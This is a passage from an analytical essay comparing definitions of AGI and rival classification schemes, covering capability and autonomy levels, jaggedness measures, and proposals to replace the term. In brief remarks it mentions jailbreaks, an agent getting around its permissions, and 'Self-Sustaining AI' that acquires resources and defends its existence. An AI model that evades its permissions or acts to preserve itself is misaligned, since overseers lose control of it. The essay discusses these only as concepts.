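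Genewein and colleagues drop the word "skilled" and describe Competent AGI as "median human-level" on most cognitive tasks and as roughly the intelligence of one person. But the median adult can't program, read an X-ray or draft a contract. The original standard, which includes "skilled", therefore demands much more than matching a typical person, as does Nilsson's employment test. Burnell and colleagues use another group for their cognitive profiles, adults who have finished upper secondary school. Legg is an author of all three papers, which suggests that even close collaborators can find it hard to keep the comparison group fixed.

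People also become more capable as their tools improve. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. To avoid this problem, they compare AGI with individuals today, and superintelligence with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. Fixing the date keeps the standard stable, just as a dated list of jobs does for economic definitions.

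### A separate scale for autonomy

Unlike OpenAI, Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition of AGI, because people can choose to keep control of a very capable system. Their second scale describes how a person and an AI share the work.

| Level of autonomy | Who does what | Example | Capability likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
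| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and the AI does routine parts | Grammar checker | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI coordinate as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
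| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

More capability makes more autonomy possible, but doesn't make it desirable. Even if fully self-driving cars were everywhere, people learning to drive would still need ordinary cars for practice and tests.

Developers have let AI work alone before reaching Exceptional AGI. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI autonomously found, checked and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. This may not count as the fifth level, because Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI acts as people intend without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. The scale therefore combines how much freedom people give a system with whether it can be trusted with that freedom, so an agent that runs unsupervised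 for a week and then does something nobody wanted would not fully meet the fifth level.

### What rises on the other ladders

Other organisations have also proposed scales with about five levels, but they don't all measure the same thing. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported on an internal OpenAI scale for progress towards AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists its five stages:

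1. chatbots, which can hold a conversation;
2. reasoners, which solve problems at a human level;
3. agents, which can take actions;
4. innovators, which can aid in invention;
5. organisations, which can do the work of an entire organisation.

According to PYMNTS, a reasoner should solve problems as well as someone with a doctorate, and an agent should be able to act for a user for several days. OpenAI told its staff that it was at the first stage and close to the second.

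Almost every step up this scale requires more of a different quality. Going from chatbot to reasoner requires better problem solving, becoming an agent requires more independence, and becoming an innovator requires originality. AI won't necessarily acquire these qualities in that order. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can help scientists invent drugs but can't hold a conversation, so it arguably belongs at the fourth stage without having passed the first.

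Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asks where AGI falls on the scale. The charter's definition doesn't provide an obvious answer. AGI might come before the last stage, since a system could outperform people at most jobs without being able to run a whole company, but none of the first four stages is defined by the share of paid work a system can do. Axios adds that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI itself. Quartz reports that OpenAI's executives drew up the stages and may change them after feedback from employees, investors and the board. This is a conflict of interest, because the company can revise the scale on which it grades itself.

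Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a more consistent scale. They think a choice between "narrow" and "general" is too crude, and divide generality into five levels above zero. The first level covers a single task, such as one game, and the second covers mastery of a group of closely related tasks, such as board games. The third covers several domains that need different mental abilities, the fourth covers most human cognitive domains, and the fifth covers all of them. They also grade autonomy from zero to five, along with the complexity of a system's goals and its power to affect its surroundings.

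| System | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 1 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 |

The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four systems but less general than either language model, which supports keeping the scales separate, as Morris and colleagues do. The two language models have the same generality score, although Claude was more capable, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel require only that a system operate "successfully" in a domain and don't say how well. Their scale therefore describes breadth better than the grid does, but not skill, which the grid describes better. The word "majority" at the fourth level also raises the problem of choosing and counting tasks again.

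In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its AI Capability Indicators, which instead use nine separate five-level scales for abilities such as language, problem solving and vision. Each scale rises towards full human equivalence. Keeping the scales separate avoids having to decide how many weak abilities one strong ability can make up for. The disadvantage is that a system gets no single overall level.

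Anthropic's scale measures who leads only one kind of work, the company's own AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led under 1% of this work in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an outside check would be valuable. The figure reflects deployment as well as capability, since it could rise either because Claude improved or because researchers became more willing to delegate. Unlike a test score, though, it describes work that people actually handed over.

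### A floor with peaks above it

Levels work quite well for self-driving cars because driving is one job and each level describes how much of it the car can do. A general AI system has thousands of possible jobs and can be at a different level in each. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (January 2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues keep the levels but treat each one as a minimum of general capability, which a system can far exceed in some areas. They recommend reporting this unevenness separately, and warn that "human-level" doesn't have to mean "human-like".

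The *jaggedness index* measures how uneven a model's abilities are relative to people's. For each task, the calculation subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. A result of 1 means the model is one standard deviation better than the average person. A suggested cap of 3 in either direction keeps one extraordinary ability from dominating the index. The index is the standard deviation of these results across all tasks, so it is zero if a model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task.

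They illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model scores higher on both tests, and its scores are less uneven because it improved more on the test where it was weaker. Two tests are far too few for a real profile, as the paper states, but the example helps show how the index behaves.

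The comparison group also affects the jaggedness score. The paper treats the people who took the mathematics contest as experts, but uses ordinary human performance for the puzzles. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have reached the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would have raised its jaggedness from 1.50 to 2.01. The contest's maximum score of 15 also corresponds to a result of only 2.50. A model near that maximum can hardly improve its mathematics result, so progress on the puzzles makes it look smoother. The cap can also hide unevenness, because a system slightly past it on one task and far past it on another would score 3 on both and count as perfectly smooth.

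A model's jaggedness also depends on the list of tasks, so the same model could look smooth on one list and jagged on another. Morris, Altman and colleagues discuss three kinds of list. Mental abilities make a short list that suits cognitive definitions of AGI, but researchers haven't established that high scores on it lead to good performance at real tasks. Practical skills mean more to users, but one European database has about 14,000 of them, and any shorter selection is partly arbitrary. Records of what people use AI for show its effects directly, but only after those effects have occurred.

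The idea of a floor is helpful, but it doesn't settle which level a system has reached. Morris, Altman and colleagues allow for "valleys of lower performance" even when the general floor is high, so the floor isn't simply the system's worst ability. The agent with 20 weak tasks out of 100 might therefore have a Competent floor with some valleys, or an Emerging floor with many peaks. The paper has a formula for the unevenness but none for the floor, so someone still has to decide how many valleys a given floor allows.

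That decision matters because Morris, Altman and colleagues base predictions on a system's floor. They think systems with an Emerging floor are less likely to have large effects on society or jobs, even with impressive peaks, because useful work probably requires some minimum of memory or planning. A system with a Competent floor and the right peaks might be able to replace workers in particular sectors. If current models are not yet Competent, as Genewein and colleagues judge, Anthropic's figures are hard to reconcile with these predictions, because a system with an Emerging floor would be leading a quarter of the research at one of the main AI companies. Anthropic's ratings may be too generous, or the models may deserve a higher level. A low floor may also matter less than expected when skilled people are there to compensate for it.

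## Proposals to replace AGI with separate categories

Scales like DeepMind's keep the term "AGI" and divide it into steps. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, would rather drop the term. In *Retiring “AGI”* (2025), he argues that it covers two different goals and that progress towards one won't lead to the other.

Kanan separates two goals, *economic automation* and a *synthetic mind*. He compares the first to the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, which answers any question and operates other systems but has no goals of its own. A synthetic mind is aware of itself, keeps learning from experience and pursues its own goals. He thinks that today's large language models are already achieving economic automation, and that the first human-like systems will appear by the mid-2030s with a different design. He also predicts that "serious researchers" will replace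 the term "AGI" within a decade with categories that separate the two.

That prediction would be hard to prove wrong, since anyone who still uses the term in 2035 might not count as serious. Kanan himself still uses it at times. His profile describes his lab's work as research towards AGI, and in the University of Rochester's *How artificial general intelligence could learn like a human* he uses the term for systems that understand, reason and learn much as people do.

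He also oversimplifies the term's history. He writes that AGI meant human-like intelligence in the 2000s, but by the 2020s most companies, including OpenAI and DeepMind, defined it by economically valuable work. However, the economic sense is as old as the term, and DeepMind's researchers define AGI by cognitive tasks. If anything, this strengthens the case for splitting the term.

### Six differences between language models and minds

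Kanan gives eight reasons why economic automation won't turn into a mind. Six are things he thinks language models lack, and two are replies to objections. He was writing about the models of 2025, and some of his claims have held up better than others.

Kanan begins with goals. He sees no reason why learning to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, should give a language model desires. In his view, a model that "asks" for something is only generating text. This argument leaves out part of the training. As Kanan explains in the Rochester interview, developers later adjust a model using examples and human feedback, which also shape its behaviour. In ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra had to work out the goal before it could reach it, though the people who set the test gave it the task of winning. Kanan is right if an "intrinsic" goal is one that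 nobody gave the system, but it isn't obvious that human goals would qualify, since evolution and upbringing gave us most of ours.

Kanan also argues that a model can act only if developers connect it to tools and give it permission. Without this scaffolding, he writes, it is just "text-in, text-out". This is still literally true, but the amount of scaffolding is not a good measure of how much a system can do without a person. Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3 with a minimal harness, and OpenAI's AI found security flaws in Linux and drafted repairs on its own. Scaffolding doesn't guarantee control either. Kanan warns about excessive permissions and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. An agent that finds a way around its permissions is no longer under human control, even if it still runs in a loop that people wrote.

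Kanan's claim about learning is stronger. He compares a conversation to a growing Word document that the model never absorbs into its parameters, which is still true of Astra. But he says models don't improve from day to day "without external machinery", and developers can supply that machinery. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an add-on memory module, which, if it worked, would remove the difference without replacing the language model.

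Kanan also thinks that models lack *grounding*, a connection between their concepts and the world. He imagines a scholar without a body who spends millennia reading and is then suddenly able to see. His standard is lower than this example suggests. He requires a system to choose what to attend to and what to learn next, and to update its internal model from feedback, but it doesn't have to be a robot and its environment can be simulated. Astra does much of this when it explores an unfamiliar game, though it doesn't carry what it learns into the next game.

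Grounding may also require less physical practice than Kanan's scholar implies. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025) quotes results for V-JEPA 2-AC, a Meta model that learned from web video and a small amount of robot data. The model planned how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, without any data from the robots in those laboratories or training for those tasks. V-JEPA 2-AC isn't a language model, so Kanan could still be right that grounding needs a different design.

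Kanan writes that models can't recognize the gaps in their knowledge because training teaches them to believe everything they read. That can't be quite right, because a model that has to predict both an astronomy textbook and a flat-earth pamphlet can't treat both as true, and it predicts better if it can tell which one it is processing. A model's stated confidence, which Kanan dismisses as "just more tokens", should be judged against outcomes, just as a weather forecaster's 70% chance of rain is judged by whether it rains on about 70% of such days.

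Models have done poorly on tests related to metacognition. GPT-5 failed the hallucination test, and newer models wasted moves in ARC-AGI-3 on mistaken theories about the games. These results show that the models' self-monitoring was weak, but not that they had none. It is hard to be more precise without better tests.

Finally, Kanan argues that models think only in text and only when someone prompts them, whereas a person would still have thoughts in a sensory deprivation tank. He doesn't think a hidden scratchpad helps, because the scratchpad is also text. People can try out an idea and reject it before they put it into words.

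Astra's results make this less convincing. With OpenAI's memory features, it did nearly as well on ARC-AGI-3 when its reasoning setting was "none". It must have chosen its moves largely through the numerical calculations that come before each token, which aren't in words. Astra therefore seems able to do quite a lot without writing out its reasoning, though this doesn't show that it imagines the consequences of a move as a person might. The need for a prompt is even easier to remove, since a timer could prompt a model every second.

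### Can one path lead to the other?

Even if Kanan were right about all six differences, they would show only that language models are not human-like minds today, and would not rule out their becoming such minds later.

Kanan argues well against the idea that language models will "wake up" if they get big enough. A model that never updates its parameters won't start doing so because it has more of them. But companies also add tools and memory to their models, and they have good commercial reasons to add most of what Kanan thinks a mind needs: continual learning, private simulation before acting, grounding, metacognition, and a coherent self with lasting goals. Employers would gladly pay for a system that learns on the job, thinks before acting, and asks for help when it needs it. Only the coherent self with lasting goals seems commercially doubtful, and even there, an agent working on a year-long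 project would need to keep track of its goal.

Kanan could reply that a system with all these additions would have a different architecture and so would no longer be on the economic path. That would make it true by definition that the economic path never leads to a mind, and we could learn nothing from it about what OpenAI or Google will build.

Chollet makes a similar argument by analogy, saying that better clocks don't lead to a time machine, but he assumes what he needs to show. We know of no way to turn a clock into a time machine, whereas people disagree about whether there is a way to turn a language model into a mind. Helen Toner's *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025) lists whether AI will basically remain a tool as one of three technical disagreements at the heart of AI policy.

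Kanan offers one way to test his view. He doubts that systems on the economic path can invent new science or found new research programmes. He may be right so far, since the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues mention are impressive but don't amount to a new field. But he also admits that few people do either, so this is a poor way to tell economic automation from a human-like mind.

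### Cognition, selfhood and moral status

Kanan's synthetic minds have a range of mental abilities, a self with its own goals, and possibly a claim to moral consideration. He thinks that agency, an understanding of oneself and others, and the capacity to suffer or flourish would together push us towards giving an AI such consideration. These traits can occur separately, though it is natural to imagine them in one machine because ordinary adults have them all. Someone with severe amnesia can't store new memories but still deserves moral consideration. A system might score 100% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues without having any feelings or goals of its own.

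A system that learned continually but had no self would fit neither of Kanan's paths well. Such a system is plausible, and might be just what a company would want. Kanan argues for governing each path on its own terms, but a regulator would first have to decide which path the system was on.

A machine mind may not be human-like. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, in patterns we don't see in people. They call this "strange intelligence", as opposed to "familiar intelligence". A strange intelligence might have a self, and even deserve moral consideration, without much resembling a person.

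Goldfeder and colleagues divide the existing definitions more finely. They sort them by whether a system must do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: all tasks, important tasks, tasks humans can do, or only important tasks humans can do. They then group the definitions into three clusters. "Adaptive Generalists" learn efficiently, "Cognitive Mirrors" match human mental abilities, and "Economic Engines" do useful work. Kanan's second path combines the first two clusters, even though a system could match an adult's abilities after extremely inefficient training.

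Goldfeder and colleagues consider adding a scale for subjective experience but leave it out because they know of no test that could show engineers whether they were making progress. This makes sense for a map of engineering goals, but it means the map can't help someone decide whether it is wrong to switch a system off.

### Soft AGI, hard AGI and cognitive automation

*We Are Confusing Two Types of AGI* (Miessler, 2026) keeps the term but divides it into soft and hard AGI. Soft AGI is a product that imitates general learning well enough to replace knowledge workers. Hard AGI is a technology that has human-level general learning, so it can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as any human. Miessler, a technology writer, finds hard AGI more interesting but cares more about soft AGI, because employers won't mind whether the system that replaces their staff has human-level general learning.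 He expects at least one soft AGI product in 2026 or 2027, which would attend new employees' orientation, take instructions from a manager and work with the rest of the team.

It is hard to say what makes this an imitation. A system that joins an unfamiliar company, learns how it works and does the job has learned something. Systems may differ in how much training they need, or in whether they can learn a completely different job, but these are differences of degree. Miessler's definitions also set different standards of performance. Soft AGI only has to be good enough to replace a worker, while hard AGI has to equal the best human at most cognitive tasks, which is far above what most people mean by "human-level". A system could therefore learn as generally as a person and still not count as hard AGI.

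If the term is kept, people can also still argue about what qualifies as AGI. Aguilera Briones recalls the dispute over a 2023 claim that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI. People largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. Under Miessler's scheme, they could have the same argument about whether the model was soft or hard.

Chollet avoids the term and divides AI into three kinds:

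- *Cognitive automation* uses software to do tasks that people normally do. Programmers either write the rules by hand or fit a model to a large number of examples.
- *Cognitive assistance* helps people to understand things and make better decisions, like an extension of their own minds.
- *Cognitive autonomy* would mean artificial minds that exist for their own sake, set their own goals and adapt to situations that their makers did not foresee. They might even have feelings.

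Chollet thinks assistance can use the same technology as automation. An image generator automates work when it produces pictures to order and assists when it is part of a designer's software. He therefore distinguishes automation from assistance by how people use a system, and automation from autonomy by what the system is. Assistance is a useful category for an employer but a confusing one for a forecaster, because the same model can move between automation and assistance without changing.

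Chollet wrote the essay when fully driverless taxis were just beginning to carry the public in San Francisco, and its description of AI is now out of date. He claimed that AI could not adapt to situations it wasn't designed for. ARC-AGI-3 tests a form of that ability, and Astra now does well on it, but no one has shown that Astra exists for its own sake. Adapting to the unexpected and having a will of one's own are therefore separate achievements, though Chollet's idea of autonomy, like Kanan's synthetic mind, combines them.

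### The Turing Trap

Kanan sees economic automation and human-likeness as different directions, but Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that human-likeness makes people's work easy to automate. The more closely a machine matches what workers already do, the more easily an employer can use it to replace them. The trap is that income and power then go to whoever owns the machines, and workers may have no bargaining power left to recover them. Brynjolfsson contrasts this with *augmentation*, in which a machine does things people can't do, such as scanning billions of web pages, and makes the people who use it more valuable.

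Brynjolfsson thinks augmentation also creates more wealth. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had endless leisure and free clay pots, but nothing like modern living standards or medicine, because most of the value that economies have created since then comes from new goods and services. He nevertheless expects too much automation, because researchers find it easier to copy a human ability than to think of a new one, and managers find it easier to cut costs than to find new markets. American taxes also favor automation. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains.

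Brynjolfsson and Kanan mean different things by "human-like", so they disagree less than they seem to. Brynjolfsson's argument only requires that a machine can produce what a clerk produces, even if it has nothing like a clerk's mind. He prefers "human-like" to "human-level" because intelligence has many dimensions. He adds that AGI, taken literally, would be able to solve any problem that any human, animal or machine can solve, so it wouldn't be human-like.

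Even in Brynjolfsson's sense, a machine can replace people without being very human-like, as automated phone menus did. Augmentation can also eliminate jobs. He uses the bulldozer as an example of a machine that makes its driver more valuable, but a bulldozer can also do the work of many people with shovels. Kanan expects something similar in offices, where AI that makes each worker much more productive could let companies operate with far fewer of them. Brynjolfsson accepts in a footnote that it can be hard in practice to tell technology that complements workers from technology that replaces them. Which of the two a given system mostly does depends largely on how much more of the product customers want when it gets cheaper. When jet engines made pilots more productive, people flew so much more that airlines needed more pilots.

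### Seven kinds of AI and four milestones

Two categories also seem too few to Hendrycks and colleagues. In the discussion at the end of their paper on cognitive profiles, they list seven kinds of AI that could be strategically important:

- *Pandemic AI* can design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
- *Cyberwarfare AI* can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on infrastructure such as power grids.
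- *Self-Sustaining AI* can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- *AGI* matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.
- *Recursive AI* can do all the research and development needed to create much more advanced AI, without human input.
- *Superintelligence* greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest.
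- *Replacement AI* does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones, so that human labour is economically obsolete.

Some of these kinds of AI could arrive either before or after AGI, so they are not successive stages, and one system could belong to several kinds. A language model with no lasting memory might become Pandemic AI, which is a good reason not to treat AGI as the threshold for concern. Hendrycks and colleagues place economic capability under Replacement AI rather than AGI, and point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

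The list has no name for a system that can do, say, 60% of paid work. Such a system might satisfy OpenAI's charter and put many people out of work, but it wouldn't be Replacement AI, and if it had a poor memory it wouldn't be AGI either. Machines may be able to do only parts of most jobs for a long time. In 2018, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That result is old, but the distinction between some tasks and all of them still matters, and a list whose only economic category is total replacement doesn't capture it.

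The bar for recursive AI is equally high. Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, which is well short of that bar. Even AI that led 90% of the research might speed up progress enormously without qualifying.

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposes a shorter list in a 2026 essay. She compares AGI to a "fuzzy cloud" of many related ideas. She argues that the term was useful when AI systems, such as spam filters, were clearly far from all of them. AI now meets some definitions of AGI and falls far short of others, so people who use the word may mean completely different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) even describes "AGI systems with narrow capabilities", although "general" was meant to exclude narrow systems.

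Toner thinks that people mainly use the term to predict either a sudden change in how the world works or a lot more progress to come. For more progress, she suggests simply saying "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or "superintelligence", which is also vague but still far enough from current systems to be useful. One of her readers replied that people had already started to misuse that word too. For a sudden change, she recommends naming the milestone that would cause it:

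| Milestone | Why it would matter |
|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research and development | It could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself |
| AI as adaptable as people | It could cause massive and permanent job losses |
| Self-sufficient AI | It would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | People should treat it very differently |

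Toner's list separates adaptability from moral status, two things Kanan bundles together. Toner also explains why each milestone matters, which Miessler and Chollet mostly leave to the reader. Some of the milestones are still imprecise. "As adaptable as people" depends on which people, which tasks and how much training time, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. But they are less vague than "AGI", and they make it clearer what people disagree about, such as whether AI is conscious.

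Toner's proposal is more ambitious than her earlier advice. In her first Substack post, in April 2025, she wrote that AGI "tends to confuse more than it clarifies", and she mostly used "human-level AI" instead. She liked that phrase partly because it was so obviously vague that people would ask what she meant. By 2026 she wanted writers to say what they meant before anyone asked. Like Kanan, she expects talk of when AGI will arrive to seem outdated in ten years, but she doesn't expect the term to disappear quickly.

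### What two categories leave out

The largest collection of alternatives is Matthijs Maas's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* (2023), which reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms. Maas sorts the terms into four groups by what they describe: the form of an advanced AI system, how researchers might build it, its effects on society, or its specific dangerous capabilities. "AGI" and "strong AI" describe a form, while "transformative AI" describes an effect.

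Kanan separates his two paths mainly by the form AI takes and the route to it. He defines economic automation partly by the work it does, but also assumes it will consist of language models and the software around them. A system with some other design that automated most office work would therefore meet only part of his definition. His categories also don't distinguish a world in which AI can do most jobs from one in which it has taken them. They put a language model that helps someone make a virus on the same path as one that tidies up spreadsheets. Kanan discusses misuse and the concentration of power, but his categories don't help identify the systems most likely to cause either.

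Maas doesn't try to choose the best term, because people define AI for different purposes. An engineer who wants to build it may need to describe its form or the route to it. A social scientist usually finds a term for its effects more useful, and a regulator a term for its effects or dangerous capabilities. A term that describes form can mislead a regulator into waiting for fully general AI while less general systems are already doing harm. Waiting for Kanan's synthetic minds has the same weakness.

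Maas also gives two reasons for keeping the old term in public debate. First, AI companies say they are trying to build AGI, and even people who doubt that it is possible have an interest in holding the companies to account for that aim. That would be harder if critics stopped using the word. Second, a term can be useful without an agreed definition. People disagree about what counts as "the environment", but governments still have environmental policies. Their regulations, however, set limits for particular pollutants instead of relying on the word alone, and the schemes below attempt something similar for AGI.

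| Scheme | Categories | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Kanan | Economic automation; self-aware, continually learning synthetic minds | The system's design, and whether it has a self and its own goals |
| Miessler | Soft AGI; hard AGI | Whether the system imitates general learning or really has it |
| Chollet | Cognitive automation, assistance and autonomy | How people use the system, and whether it can set its own goals and adapt to the unforeseen |
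| Brynjolfsson | Automation; augmentation | Whether the technology replaces workers or makes them more valuable |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Familiar intelligence; strange intelligence | Whether strengths and weaknesses follow a pattern we know |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Adaptive Generalists; Cognitive Mirrors; Economic Engines | Learning tasks or doing them, and the range of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Pandemic, Cyberwarfare, Self-Sustaining, Recursive and Replacement AI; AGI; superintelligence | The strategically important thing the system can do |
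| Toner | Automated AI research; human-like adaptability; self-sufficiency; moral status | The change in the world that each milestone could cause |
| Maas | Terms for form, route, effects on society and dangerous capabilities | The aspect of AI that a term describes |

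## Whether economic capability and human-like cognition come apart

Kanan's two categories, and similar ones, are useful only if a system can belong to one and not the other. Four cases, some real and some imagined, suggest how machines might have economic capability without human-like cognition, or the reverse, though some are weaker evidence than they seem.

### A phone, an expensive mind and a crowd of specialists

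Hendrycks and colleagues use the iPhone as an example of something that has earned billions of dollars without being intelligent. Those earnings aren't evidence of economic capability, because the iPhone is a consumer product and doesn't do anybody's job. A better example would do work that an employer would otherwise pay a person for. Automated phone menus do this, but they replace only a small part of a receptionist's work.

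A machine might have every ability of a well-educated adult but cost $1,000 an hour to run. It could do a clerk's work, but nobody would pay that much for it. Whether it has economic capability depends on the definition. It could qualify under OpenAI's charter, which doesn't mention cost, but not under Togelius's or Karnofsky's definitions, which both require a price that can compete with a person's.

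GPT-6 Astra is a small example of a system that performs a cognitive task at a much higher cost than people do. Its best run on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, many times what the human testers were paid. Turning its reasoning off raised the cost to $49,791 and lowered the score to 35.2%. Intelligence doesn't require such high costs, since ARC Prize estimates that a tester's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game.

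Price aside, human-like cognition without economic capability is hard to imagine. A machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities might not know how to do a clerk's job at first, but it could learn, as people do. The main exceptions are jobs that need a body and jobs that customers want a human to do.

The opposite case, economic capability without human-like cognition, seems more likely. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described what he called comprehensive AI services, a large number of AI services that would each handle a limited kind of task and together could do all the work people do. No single service would need a human range of abilities. One might read X-rays and another check contracts, and some would develop new services as new kinds of work appeared.

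The split between economic capability and human-like cognition depends on what we count as the system, and much of it disappears if we judge the same system on both. The X-ray service would fail nearly every test in a cognitive profile, but it also couldn't do most paid work. The whole collection of services could do that work, but it might pass many of the cognitive tests too. It would include a database, which would give it a memory, and developing a new service is a way of learning a new task. Burnell and colleagues already test a model together with its tools, so they would have little reason to exclude the collection.

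Some of the gap between economic capability and human-like cognition could remain. If the collection of services needed a million examples to develop each new service, it would do all of today's work but learn new work far less efficiently than a person. It would not be very intelligent by Chollet's definition, but employers would notice this inefficiency only when the work changed.

### A worker with no lasting memory

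Companies already sell something close to the last case. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, yet the best model of its generation did at least as well as experts in nearly half the comparisons on GDPval, which supplies the files needed for each task. An employer can get a lot of work from a system that cannot store long-term memories, if someone gives it all the relevant information each time.

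Developers have found ways to automatically use a system's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues object to this practice, which they call *capability contortions*. Instead of remembering a project, a model can read the project's entire history at the start of each session, if its context window is long enough. Instead of recalling a fact from its training and perhaps inventing one, it can search for the answer.

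Rereading all past records takes more computation as the records grow. Suppose an AI receptionist has 100 conversations a day, which add 15,000 words to its records, and it reads all its records before each conversation. With one day's records, it has to process 1.5 million words a day. With fifty days' records, it has to process 75 million, although the job hasn't become any harder. Developers can shorten the records, but then the receptionist may lose detail it needs. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts also make it harder for a model to attend to relevant information, and that longer contexts won't be enough for work that builds up over weeks.

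Search has a different limitation because it only finds what someone has written down. A human receptionist knows which visitor gets angry when kept waiting, and this may not be in any document.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that contortions, or workarounds for missing abilities, create a false impression of general ability. For an employer, though, a workaround that works is as good as the ability it replaces. Economic capability doesn't depend on human-like memory for a task that takes an afternoon, but a job that takes six months to learn may require something that works much like memory.

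Software can also substitute for abilities other than memory. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that tracks what is happening in the background can make up for a model's weak grasp of *object permanence*, the fact that things still exist when out of sight. Clearly described tools can likewise help a model that is bad at working out what it could do with an object.

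### Matching cognitive profiles to jobs

If economic capability depends on human-like abilities, a system's cognitive profile should predict which jobs it can do. In an August 2026 study, Prunty and colleagues try to make profiles useful for this kind of prediction. They compare an AI system to a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres helps you predict the next jump better than knowing that they have cleared 85% of their jumps, because the percentage depends on how high the bars were.

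The researchers therefore began by measuring what level of each mental ability existing benchmarks require. They listed 18 abilities and had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate about 19,500 benchmark questions on each one, from 0 if the question doesn't require the ability to 5 if it requires a very high level of it. The two models' ratings didn't agree for attention or for remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped those two abilities. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because hard questions tended to require several at once.

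They then gave the questions to six systems: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini. They used a statistical model to estimate each system's abilities from its right and wrong answers. In this model, a system's weakest relevant ability matters most, but stronger abilities can partly compensate for it.

To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehousing to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job, such as checking or building rapport. For each activity, the employee designed an imaginary "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five abilities the robot would need most.

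A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities, weighted by the employees' points. For example, the six systems average 4.02 for language and 1.99 for planning, on a logarithmic scale. An activity that depended equally on those two would score about 3.0, while one that depended equally on language and social cognition, where the systems average 4.08, would score about 4.05.

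| Group of abilities | Correct answers to questions that require it | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Combining and controlling information | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Memory for events | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Planning and imagining actions | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Understanding causes and uses of objects | 56.8% | 1.22 |
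| Object permanence | 45.8% | 0.29 |

All six systems had similar profiles, with their greatest strengths in knowledge, language and social understanding. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out mainly in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next-best system scored 2.37. Whatever the activity, the employees gave the most weight to planning, knowledge, language and two kinds of memory.

The estimates should be treated with some caution. The systems did almost as well on questions that require planning as on those that require factual knowledge (57.3% and 59.0%), but their estimated abilities in the two areas are very different. Nearly every question requires both, so how the statistical model attributes mistakes to each ability depends on its assumptions. Each ability also has its own rating scale, and the researchers acknowledge that a 4 on one doesn't mean the same as a 4 on another, which makes it difficult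 to say that a system is worse at planning than at knowing facts.

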